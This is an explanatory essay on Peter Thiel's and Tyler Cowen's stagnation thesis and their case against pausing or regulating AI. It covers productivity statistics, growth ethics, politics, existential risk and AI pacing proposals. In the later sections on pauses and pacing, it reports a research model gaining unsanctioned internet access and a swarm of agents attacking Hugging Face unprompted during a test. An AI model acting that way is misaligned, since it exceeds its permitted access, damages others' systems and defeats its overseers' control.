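# Stagnation as the greater danger: the Thiel–Cowen case against slowing AI

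## The claim that technological progress has slowed since about 1970

The Thiel–Cowen case against slowing AI consists of two overlapping arguments that Peter Thiel and Tyler Cowen made separately. Thiel is an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was Facebook's first outside investor. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*. Both hold that technological progress slowed after about 1970 and that a civilization that stops advancing is in serious danger, and both have drawn on this view to oppose pausing or heavily regulating AI. They differ on why progress slowed, which matters a good deal for what AI could do about it.

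The historical part of the case is the stagnation thesis, the claim that technological progress outside computing slowed sharply after about 1970, as did the rise in living standards it brings. The thesis is about the rate of progress, so it is consistent with the arrival of smartphones and with people being richer now than in 1970.

Economists usually look for technological progress in total factor productivity, the growth of output that more labour and more capital do not explain. The standard calculation gives capital a weight of about one third and labour about two thirds, roughly their shares of national income:

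growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − ⅓ × growth in capital − ⅔ × growth in hours worked

If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, the remainder is about 1.3%. This is a crude proxy for technological progress, because better management raises it, a recession lowers it, and an invention that nobody uses doesn't change it. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is easier to measure and gets more attention in the news, but it also rises when firms buy more machines.

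### Cowen: the easy gains ran out

Cowen set out his version in *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book published in 2011. He argued that the United States had grown quickly by using up "low-hanging fruit". Settlers had free land. Industry had the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electricity and the car, which later decades spread and refined. The country also had many bright people with little education, whom schooling could make far more productive. The share of American teenagers who finished high school rose from 6% in 1900 to close to 80% by the time of the book, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ethics@Work*, and a country can make that jump only once.

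Cowen's main evidence was median family income. He calculated that if it had kept growing at its early postwar rate, it would have passed $90,000 by the time he wrote. It was actually about $60,000. In a comment on the economics site Econlib, he called the slowdown in median income growth "striking, not slight".

Median income is weak evidence for a claim about technology, though. A review of the book from the Cato Institute accepted that median family income had grown more slowly after 1973 than between 1945 and 1973, but pointed out that output per person had grown much faster than median income since 1973. That gap reflects who received the gains, and a shortage of inventions does not obviously explain it. A George Mason colleague objected in Cafe Hayek's *The Great Stagnation?* (2011) that "stagnation" means standing still, and that Cowen would have an easier time defending a fall in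 the growth rate. The free land also fits the dates badly, since the Census Bureau declared the frontier closed in 1890, some eighty years before the slowdown.

Cowen never thought the slowdown was permanent. He wrote in the subtitle of *The Great Stagnation* that America "Got Sick, and Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and he expected new science to produce more easy gains in time.

### Thiel: society stopped allowing it

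Thiel made his case in "The End of the Future", which *National Review* published on 3 October 2011. The essay opens with verses from the Book of Revelation about famine prices for wheat and barley. *Is it the End of the Future?*, a response in The Stanford Review, the student paper Thiel founded, reprinted the verses in full. Thiel went through technology field by field, whereas Cowen relied on one income series. Ngo and Nixon's collection of Thiel's statements includes much of the essay.

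Travel got faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, but then got slower when Concorde retired in 2003. Oil cost more in real terms in 2011 than during the 1979–80 crisis, and nuclear power had never become "too cheap to meter". Grain yields rose 126% between 1950 and 1980 but only 47% in the next three decades. Life expectancy for American men rose 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010.

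These examples vary in quality. In the grain figures, annual growth fell from about 2.8% to about 1.3%, a real slowdown in something people need. The life expectancy figures show less than a year's difference over two decades. The energy example has held up worst. Thiel dismissed clean technology as too expensive and thought dirtier coal might replace expensive oil, but the International Renewable Energy Agency later found that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

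Thiel's income arithmetic also depends on a doubtful assumption about inflation. He put the growth of average income since 1973 at about 0.7% a year and added 0.2% for health insurance and other benefits. If official statistics understated inflation by 0.9 points a year, he wrote, the whole gain would disappear. But in 1996 a commission under the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the official index overstated inflation by about 1.1 points a year. Correcting for that would double Thiel's growth rate.

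Thiel's best-known slogan, which comes more from his talks than from the essay, is that there has been fast progress in the world of "bits" (software and the internet) but little in the world of "atoms" (energy, transport, housing and medicine). He has said he would rather argue about whether the slowdown happened than about why, because the second question divides people by party. Torenberg's *The World According to Peter Thiel* sums up his explanation as a society that outlawed work on atoms, so talented people went into bits. In this account, regulators made drugs, supersonic jets and reactors too costly or illegal to build. Thiel attributes the rules to fear, a culture that no longer believes in a better future, and institutions that will not take risks, including universities and short-sighted venture capital funds.

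So Cowen thinks the obstacle is mostly natural, while Thiel thinks it is mostly political. If Cowen is right, repealing rules would help somewhat, but the country would still have to wait for a new general breakthrough, and AI is an obvious candidate. If Thiel is right, a breakthrough in software could leave most of the stagnation in place, because permits and clinical trials would remain obstacles.

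Thiel has also offered an explanation for the slowdown that blames no one. He told the investor Eric Weinstein that manufacturing may still raise its productivity by 5% a year, but that this adds much less to overall growth once manufacturing has shrunk from 60% of the economy to 20%. On those numbers, its contribution falls from three percentage points to one. Nurses, waiters and kindergarten teachers now do much of the work, and their jobs have been hard to automate.

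### The productivity record

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973. The average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which implies an average of about 1.8% since 1973. If the earlier pace had continued, an hour of work would now produce roughly 70% more than it does. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, identifies only one interruption to the slow period, when growth rose to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Total factor productivity growth slowed more sharply. The economist Robert Gordon calculated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that its rate after 1970 was barely a third of its 1920–1970 rate.

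The slowdown after 1970 looks milder over a longer period. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) plotted American income per person since 1870 against a line rising by 2% a year, and the two stay fairly close apart from upheavals such as the Great Depression. On this view, growth was unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century and has since returned to normal.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treated growth as the product of the number of researchers and the productivity of each. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. They then compared this number with results in whole economies, single firms and particular technologies.

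Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling held steady for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year. Crop yields and medical research followed the same pattern. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

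The sharp fall in research productivity in chips is the strongest evidence for Cowen's side of the disagreement. Chips are the central success of the world of bits, and nobody outlawed them, so regulation cannot be the whole explanation. But the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured across the whole economy goes back to the 1930s, so it does not explain why growth slowed in the early 1970s. Something else must have happened then, and the regulation Thiel blames is one candidate among several, including the 1973 oil shock.

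### Two objections

The statistics may miss the progress, since search engines, maps and video calls are free to users and so barely enter measured output. Carson (2012), in *The Great Stagnation*, went further and argued that faster technological progress had itself slowed measured growth, by making production cheaper and so shrinking the sums that statisticians add up.

Cowen granted in the book that the internet gives people a great deal of enjoyment for free. But he replied that it brings in little revenue and few jobs, and that families and governments have to pay their debts out of money income. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested the mismeasurement idea for the second slowdown, which began around 2004. That slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in missing output, and published estimates of the unmeasured value of digital services were far smaller. It had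 also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used more digital technology. Timing is also a problem for the objection, because growth fell two decades before most people had heard of the internet. Earlier statisticians missed plenty too, so mismeasurement could explain a slowdown only if it had become much worse.

The other objection is that new technology takes time to raise productivity. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw the large gains from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson describe a "J-curve" in which firms first spend heavily on reorganizing, which lowers measured productivity, and see the gains later. Thiel replied in 2011 that 38 years "seems like an awfully long time" to wait. That is a fair reply about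 computers, whose gains came around 2000 and then faded, but not about AI, which most firms have only begun to use.

### Has AI ended the stagnation?

In February 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that AI has started to raise productivity growth, based on a supposed doubling of that growth in 2025. In May, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* put the American productivity growth trend at 2.5% a year, the best since the revival of 1997–2005, but found that AI adoption remained limited. If adoption is that limited, most of the recent improvement has some other cause.

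Later official figures are more modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized gain of 3.6% for that quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* again puts the gain over the full year at 2.1%. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. By that measure, labour productivity rose just 0.2% over 2025.

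The Bureau's August figures also separate out manufacturing, the nearest thing in the data to Thiel's world of atoms:

| Growth in output per hour, per year | Business outside farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Long run | 2.1% (since 1947) | 2.1% (since 1987) |

Productivity in American factories has barely grown in almost twenty years, a record about as bleak as Thiel's account. But the long-run figure implies that it grew by nearly 4% a year between 1987 and 2007, largely because of plants that made computers and chips. On this measure, progress in the physical world slowed in the mid-2000s, a generation later than the thesis claims.

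Neither Thiel nor Cowen has claimed that AI has ended the stagnation. In June 2025 Thiel told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that the stagnation thesis still broadly held, and compared AI with the internet of the late 1990s. Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in those years, so the comparison implies a moderate effect. Cowen had suggested by the end of 2020, as the first mRNA vaccines arrived, that the stagnation might be ending, but he expects only a small effect from AI. According to a description of his 2026 keynote reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicted that "human bottlenecks" would hold the rise in growth to about half a point, from 2% to 2.5%.

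Thiel did misjudge how soon AI would arrive. In 2015 he told Cowen that it was "quite a bit further away than people think", but by 2026 AI was settling famous open questions in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that it will, but they write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a celebrated question about the equations of fluid flow. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, growth depends on a constantly rising number of researchers, and the supply of people is limited. Software that does research lifts that limit, even if each new idea still takes more effort than the last.

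But a proof is a discovery, and the stagnation thesis is also about how people live. To change how people live, a discovery also needs engineering, testing, factories, permits and customers, and only engineering gets much faster when a model reasons better. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags". Coyle argues that growth means meeting people's needs and wants, and that few economists have yet asked which ones AI will meet. A drug that an AI system designs this year can't raise life expectancy until it has passed its trials and patients are taking it. Most of what AI achieved in 2026 was also in computing and mathematics, which were never part of the slowdown that the thesis describes.

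Thiel proposed a test in his conversation with Weinstein, saying that if automation is really happening, "we'll see in the productivity numbers". A return to the 1947–1973 pace would mean productivity growth of about 2.8% a year, sustained for long enough to rule out a temporary rise like the one around 2000. The latest annual figure is 2.1%.

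## Why Cowen and Thiel think a society without growth is in danger

A country whose productivity grows by 1.8% a year rather than 2.8% still gets richer, so it is not obvious that a slowdown is dangerous. Cowen argues that future people lose an enormous amount if growth stays slightly lower for a long time. Thiel worries more about people alive now, who may turn on each other when there is no growth to share.

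### Cowen: the moral weight of compound growth

Cowen's argument in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a book of moral philosophy, starts from an old problem in economics. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have no agreed way to add up the gains and losses. Cowen avoids the problem by looking only at very large differences. In *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), he gives the example of Denmark, which is a much better place to live today than it was in 1930. Almost nobody would dispute that. He concludes that policies that lead to a much richer society are good.

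Cowen's measure of wealth, Wealth Plus, includes leisure, household production (unpaid work such as cooking and childcare) and environmental goods as well as output. A Cato Institute review of *Stubborn Attachments* objected that people will never agree on what Wealth Plus means. The objection does little harm to Cowen's main comparisons, because a society several times richer comes out ahead on almost any weighting of these goods. It matters more when the choice is between slightly faster growth and cleaner rivers, and most real policy choices are like that.

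The next premise is that growth feeds on itself. Cowen borrows the "Crusonia plant" from the economist Frank Knight, who imagined a plant that simply keeps growing. A well-run modern economy is the nearest real thing, because people build new ideas on old ones and seldom lose them. Income after *t* years at growth rate *g* is today's income multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*, which gives:

| Years | Income at 2% growth | Income at 3% growth |
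|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times today's | 1.3 times |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 100 | 7 times | 19 times |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes little difference after a decade, but after a century it leaves people more than two and a half times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Cowen notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been about as well off as Mexicans were.

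This argument is weak if benefits a century away count for little. Economists often discount the future, and at 5% a year one life today would count as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now. Cowen thinks this is absurd and argues that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Firms can still discount their cash flows, and the discount rate on wellbeing need not be exactly zero, as long as a much better future carries decisive weight.

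But even with a near-zero discount rate, a future dollar can be worth less than a dollar today. The sociologist Joshua Kim, replying to Cowen, asked why people should sacrifice anything for grandchildren who will be much richer anyway because of compound growth. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. On that assumption, a century of 2% growth brings 2.9 doublings and a century of 3% brings 4.3, so the gain in wellbeing is about 50% larger on the faster path, even though incomes end up 165% higher. Cowen concedes that a utilitarian has only "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth once people are comfortable. For the rest of his case he relies on other values, such as creativity, discovery and tolerance, which he thinks richer societies have more of. He may be right, but nobody has shown that those values compound.

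Cowen concludes from these premises that we should maximize the rate of sustainable growth without violating human rights. He thinks torturing innocent people is wrong even if it raises growth, but he says little about how far such limits extend. The rule is also his answer to uncertainty about consequences. Stopping at a traffic light can change which children people conceive, and so the later course of history. Cowen thinks only a very large goal stands out against this uncertainty.

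### Growth that has to last

The rule calls for sustainable growth, which Cowen takes to include avoiding collapse. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin, then research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked why Cowen concentrated on raising the growth rate rather than on making sure that it never falls to zero. Cowen replied that the rule already covers both. A civilization that collapses has stopped growing, so a policy that adds a point of growth while seriously endangering civilization breaks the rule. The book therefore does not rank growth above survival. Earlier drafts said much more about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Cowen cut that material because other books had covered it, and said he "never repudiated any of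 the ideas".

Cowen added that growth and stability usually go together. Stronger neighbours conquer poor societies, and an America that grew very slowly would have less to spend on science or on stopping an asteroid. Wiblin answered that this is a reason to want *enough* growth, not a reason to think that 8% is safer than 4%. Cowen pointed out that the United States was growing at only 2.7% in a boom, nowhere near a dangerous rate. That is a fair description of the American economy in 2018, but it doesn't address the case of a technology that raises growth and danger together.

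Wiblin also argued that someone who wants to help the long-term future should usually work on preventing nuclear war, because plenty of people already have a financial reason to pursue growth. Cowen agreed that nuclear weapons were "always the number one issue", but he doubted that an ordinary person could do much to reduce the risk, whereas most people could do something for growth. He was just as doubtful that societies could do much. Even if we knew that everyone had to live like hobbits for the world to survive, he thought only "brutal totalitarians" could bring that about, and that the attempt might make nuclear war more likely.

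Cowen gives growth more weight relative to survival partly because he doesn't expect civilization to last very long. On Conversations with Tyler, he called the chance of humanity disappearing within a century extremely small, but gave at least a 10% chance that within a thousand years people will have fallen back to a much poorer and more violent state. He expects civilization to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, and doubts that humans will ever leave the galaxy. The shorter the future, the less there is to gain from preventing extinction. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 100 expected years if humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, but 10,000 years if it would last a million. Many people who put preventing extinction first have the longer future in mind.

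Cowen also accepted an exception to his rule. If civilization is likely to end quite soon, he said, nobody can appeal to the distant future to decide what is best, and "it's not about growth maximization". So the argument in *Stubborn Attachments* can't settle whether to accept a risky technology without some estimate of the risk.

### Thiel: politics without growth

In "The End of the Future", Thiel wrote that the modern political order is "predicated on easy and relentless growth". Democracies work by compromise, and compromise is easier when most people can win most of the time. This argument does not depend on any view about people a thousand years from now.

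If a country has two equally large groups that each want their income to rise by 3% a year, both can have what they want when the economy grows by 3%. If it grows by 1%, one group can get its 3% only if the other loses 1%. At zero growth, every gain is somebody else's loss, and Thiel expects the losers to suspect that the winners are running a racket.

He thinks the same problem affects budgets and institutions. A government whose debt equals one year's output can run a deficit of about 4% of output without raising that ratio if the economy grows by 4% in money terms, but only about 2% if it grows by 2%. Similarly, a professor who trains ten doctoral students, each hoping for a professorship, is counting on the university system to grow tenfold within a generation. Weinstein calls such commitments "embedded growth obligations", and he and Thiel argued that the people in charge start to hide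 the truth once they can no longer meet them. Thiel told Douthat that the middle class consists of people who expect their children to do better than they did, so by his definition it disappears if they stop expecting that, whatever they earn.

The argument is weakest where it moves from slow growth to no growth. Even the slower growth since 1973 leaves a good deal to share, unless Thiel is right that official statistics understate inflation. If he is wrong, he has to argue that people become bitter when growth disappoints them, even while they are still gaining. Researchers have tested parts of this psychological claim.

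### Does slow growth damage democracy?

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the fullest case for linking growth to tolerance and democracy in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people compare their lives with how they used to live and with how others live now. When most people are doing better than they used to, they care less about their rank and are more willing to be generous. When incomes stall, they compete for rank instead. Friedman traced the pattern through American, British, French and German history and found that tolerance and democratic reform mostly advanced in good times. He acknowledged that the United States was a large exception during the Great Depression, the worst slump in its history, when it elected Franklin Roosevelt and built a welfare state while Germany turned to Hitler.

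Fast growth doesn't guarantee calm either. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) describes the American Gilded Age as a time of explosive industrial growth with rising inequality and social unrest. Joseph Stiglitz argued in a review of Friedman's book that much depends on who benefits from the growth.

Statistical work gives Thiel partial support. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied elections between the world wars and found that slumps lasting years helped the far right considerably, though a single bad year did little, and that the effect was especially strong in countries with little experience of democracy. Sahil Chinoy and colleagues surveyed about 20,000 Americans for a 2023 paper and found more zero-sum thinking among people whose families had risen less over the generations. But when Daron Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for lasting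 differences between countries in "Income and Democracy" (2008), they showed that countries did not become more democratic as they got richer, even though rich countries are more democratic. Long depressions are clearly dangerous for young democracies, but there is much less evidence that an old, rich democracy will break down because it grows at 1.5% rather than 3%.

Japan is the obvious test, because its growth fell from about 4% a year in the 1980s to about 1% after the early 1990s, and its public debt rose to more than twice its annual output. Yet Japan kept its free elections, low crime and very long life expectancy. No large extremist party emerged for three decades, though the nationalist party Sanseito won 14 upper-house seats in July 2025 on the slogan "Japanese First".

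Japan is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because much of its slowdown came from ageing. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult rose by about 32% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than in the United States. Japan could also import new medicines and software, and it relied on American military protection. Still, Japanese politics was much less nasty than Thiel's account predicts, and Thiel would need to explain why debt and disappointed expectations did so little damage there for so long.

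### Is stagnation an existential risk?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the modern idea of existential risk, sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). He called a risk existential only if it was both global and terminal, which covers extinction and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. In a 2013 paper he divided existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a flawed future that humanity cannot correct, and a good future that later falls apart. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Whether a slowdown counts as permanent stagnation depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime.

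Fifty years of slow growth followed by a recovery would be a terrible loss, but in Bostrom's terms an endurable one rather than an existential one. If growth runs at 1% instead of 2% for half a century, people end up about 39% poorer than they would have been. Once growth returns to 2%, they reach every later level of income about 25 years late. Many people would die in those years of diseases that faster progress might have cured. The slowdown since about 1970 has so far been a loss of this kind. It could become existential only indirectly, for instance if the bitter politics that Thiel predicts led to a nuclear war.

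A long plateau is more dangerous at some levels of technology than at others. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and the video series A Happier World illustrates it with a world stuck at 1920s technology, which would eventually run out of fossil fuels and collapse. A world stuck at today's level would have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics, without adequate defences against either, and even a small yearly risk would add up. In the book's notes, MacAskill cites a 2021 forecast that gave a 0.6% chance of a pandemic killing at least 95% of people by 2100. At that rate, the risk would reach about 7% over a thousand years and more than 50% over ten thousand.

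Further progress could remove such a risk. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill described far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet that might sterilize the air in a room and protect people against a very wide range of germs. But progress also created the danger. Wiblin reminded Cowen that someone in 1900 would rightly have thought human extinction unlikely in the coming century, and then physicists built the atomic bomb. Cowen expected the risk to rise over the next hundred years, as destructive power became cheaper and easier to carry. So the plateau argument supports getting past a dangerous stage, preferably with the defences arriving first, but it gives no reason to hurry into the next one. A plateau just before the invention of some terrible weapon might be safer than one just after it.

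MacAskill thinks a plateau is a real possibility because ideas are getting harder to find while birth rates fall. He compares a future with few researchers to a world that depends on Switzerland for all its inventions. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objected that the growth models behind this argument cannot support forecasts that far ahead. He quoted the economist Charles Jones, whose work MacAskill relies on, as saying that his results were not a forecast and that AI might sustain the flow of new ideas even with a shrinking population.

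Permanent stagnation meets Bostrom's definition, and one of the routes he listed in 2002 was a misguided world government that stops technological progress, which is close to the one-world state that Thiel fears. But for stagnation to be permanent, every country would have to stay stuck, because a single society that resumed progress could end the stagnation for everyone. A thousand-year plateau is only a delay if humanity survives it and then recovers. It would take up a tenth of the 10,000-year future that Cowen once used as an example, but only a thousandth of a million-year future.

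The end of growth can't be a catastrophe in itself either, because growth has to end at some point. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Schliesser doubts that atoms set the limit, since people might keep finding more valuable uses for each one, but it is hard to see how they could make each atom that much more valuable. On Bostrom's definition, whether the end of growth is a catastrophe depends on how far humanity has got by then and whether it can ever go further.

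## The argument against pausing or regulating AI, and the replies

Someone can believe that a long stagnation would be a disaster and still want AI companies to slow down for a year or two. To rule that out, Thiel and Cowen need more than the danger of stagnation. Their separate statements supply four further premises:

1. AI is the only large source of progress left.
2. Restraints on a technology tend to become permanent.
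3. Effective control of AI would require a world government.
4. Nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, so predictions of doom should not stop it.

Thiel holds premises 1 to 3, and Cowen is the main defender of premise 4. The strength of these premises depends partly on the kind of restraint. A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

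### AI as the only progress left

In the June 2025 interview with Douthat, Thiel said he would like progress on many fronts, such as trips to Mars and cures for dementia, but AI was all there was, so he would take it. He admitted that it had dangers and mentioned military drones. Douthat asked whether AI might deepen the stagnation by turning out endless passable films and ideas while putting people out of work. Thiel thought that quite possible, but he still wanted to go ahead because the alternative was "just total stagnation".

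That is an exaggeration. Solar panels, vaccines, rockets and obesity drugs have improved greatly since Thiel first wrote about stagnation, and Cowen (2023), in an essay on AI and existential risk, named biomedicine as another field that might transform the world. Thiel's modest estimate of AI also weakens his case for hurrying. If AI matters about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, as he told Douthat, delaying some of it for a year would do little harm. If it matters far more, delay would do more harm, but mistakes would also be more dangerous.

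Slowing the development of the most advanced models doesn't have to slow the use of existing ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and then shift some of it away from research on new capabilities. In its example, the share for such research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and factories would have more AI to work with at first, though it would improve more slowly.

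Others fear that slowing AI would cause a recession, since data-centre construction accounts for much of recent American growth. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that this assumes the rest of the economy would stay the same, when the resources that now go to AI would be put to other uses. That is right over a few years, though a sudden halt could still do damage before builders and investors moved to other projects.

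### The fear that restraints never end

Thiel's main examples are nuclear power and drug approval. American regulators authorized no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Since 1962, Congress has required drug companies to prove that their products work. Officials have an incentive to keep such rules, because a regulator who approves a harmful drug gets the blame, while hardly anyone notices the patients who died waiting for a good one. Thiel told Douthat that the rules also spread abroad because other countries defer to the American agencies, so an engineer who designs a small reactor can't avoid the rules by building it in Argentina.

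David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, has complained that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The usual reply, given in the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive under regulation while its technology stops advancing in the way Thiel cares about. Aviation supports both sides. Airlines carry far more people than in 1970, and far more safely, yet the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025.

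Some restraints do end, however. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists at a conference the next year agreed that most of the work could resume under strict safeguards, which the National Institutes of Health later relaxed as the feared accidents did not happen.

OpenAI's pause in 2026 was much shorter. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed eleven days later, on 1 October. Some of the rules that came out of the pause remain. According to the company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass a review before staff can use it and again before release. But OpenAI imposed the pause on itself and had strong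 commercial reasons to end it. A government agency has no such reasons, so the episode shows that a narrow pause can end but does little to answer Thiel's worry about the state.

A better reply is that anyone who fears permanent restrictions on AI has good reason to fear an AI disaster, because disasters helped bring about the restrictions in his own examples. Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter nuclear rules, Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after Fukushima. Accidents don't fully explain nuclear power's decline, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because of rising costs and weak demand.

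*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments seem unlikely to respond to that with light and temporary rules.

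Someone can therefore favour pacing because they want fast progress. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying to make this point: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Whether this is true depends on whether slower development prevents accidents and on who writes the rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, regards a pause as a blunder because progress might resume later from a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, but worries that nobody has worked out how it would operate, so policymakers who need it in a hurry will adopt a flawed version. Rules that governments improvise after a scare are the most likely to have the effects Thiel describes.

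### Antichrist or Armageddon

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before the end of history, and Armageddon is the final battle. Thiel uses Armageddon to mean any catastrophe that could end civilization, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or runaway AI. For him, the Antichrist is a one-world state with total control, or the person who builds it. He thinks people will accept such a state because they are so frightened of Armageddon, and he wants to avoid both.

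Thiel made the argument in a live interview with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler in February 2024. He said there was "a lot of truth" to the usual existential risks, but that a totalitarian world government belonged on the list and was "at least as scary". Two novels from before the First World War had imagined the Antichrist's rise without explaining why anyone would submit to him. Thiel said the explanation is easy after 1945, because the ruler only has to talk constantly about Armageddon. He pointed to *One World or None*, a film from the early atomic age, which he took to mean that only a world government could save people from the bomb. For AI, he cited a 2019 essay by Bostrom and said that stopping the risks would take effective global government, effective policing and global control of computing power. Bostrom's claim was narrower, because he was describing what a civilization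 would need if some cheap technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction.

Cowen thought a collapse into "disorderly feudalism" much more likely. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling much of the Middle East. Thiel answered that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he too would have expected chaos, but there was little terrorism and a great deal of surveillance, and it became hard to keep a secret Swiss bank account. Cowen then asked what Thiel would measure to judge whether the West would keep muddling through. Thiel said he didn't think it was "a really empirical question". That is a serious weakness in an argument about policy, because if no evidence could show that the danger of a world state is small, nobody can weigh it against the danger from AI.

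The fear itself is reasonable, though. The economist Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world state could last a very long time because it would have no free neighbours to be compared with or lose to. He guessed there was a 5% chance that such a state would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

Thiel turned the argument into a series of lectures, first in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and then in Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. According to *The Washington Post*, he said in San Francisco that the Antichrist of this century would be an opponent of all science, someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes the Nashville talks of 28 September and 5 October, which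 *Politico* obtained on tape. In them, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

Douthat had already raised the best objection in his interview with Thiel. He argued that a world ruler would need advanced technology to control everyone, including surveillance tools like Palantir's, and so might stop further progress while keeping what Thiel had helped to build. Thiel replied only that he didn't think he was doing that. In the 2024 conversation, Thiel himself had wondered whether AI was a "very centralizing technology". If it is, racing ahead could also lead to the one-world state, perhaps sooner than regulation would.

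### Pacing without a world government

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is a practical test of the claim that controlling AI requires a world state. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where current law hinders them. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

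He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now the models are good enough to learn from, and they have begun to help build their successors. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

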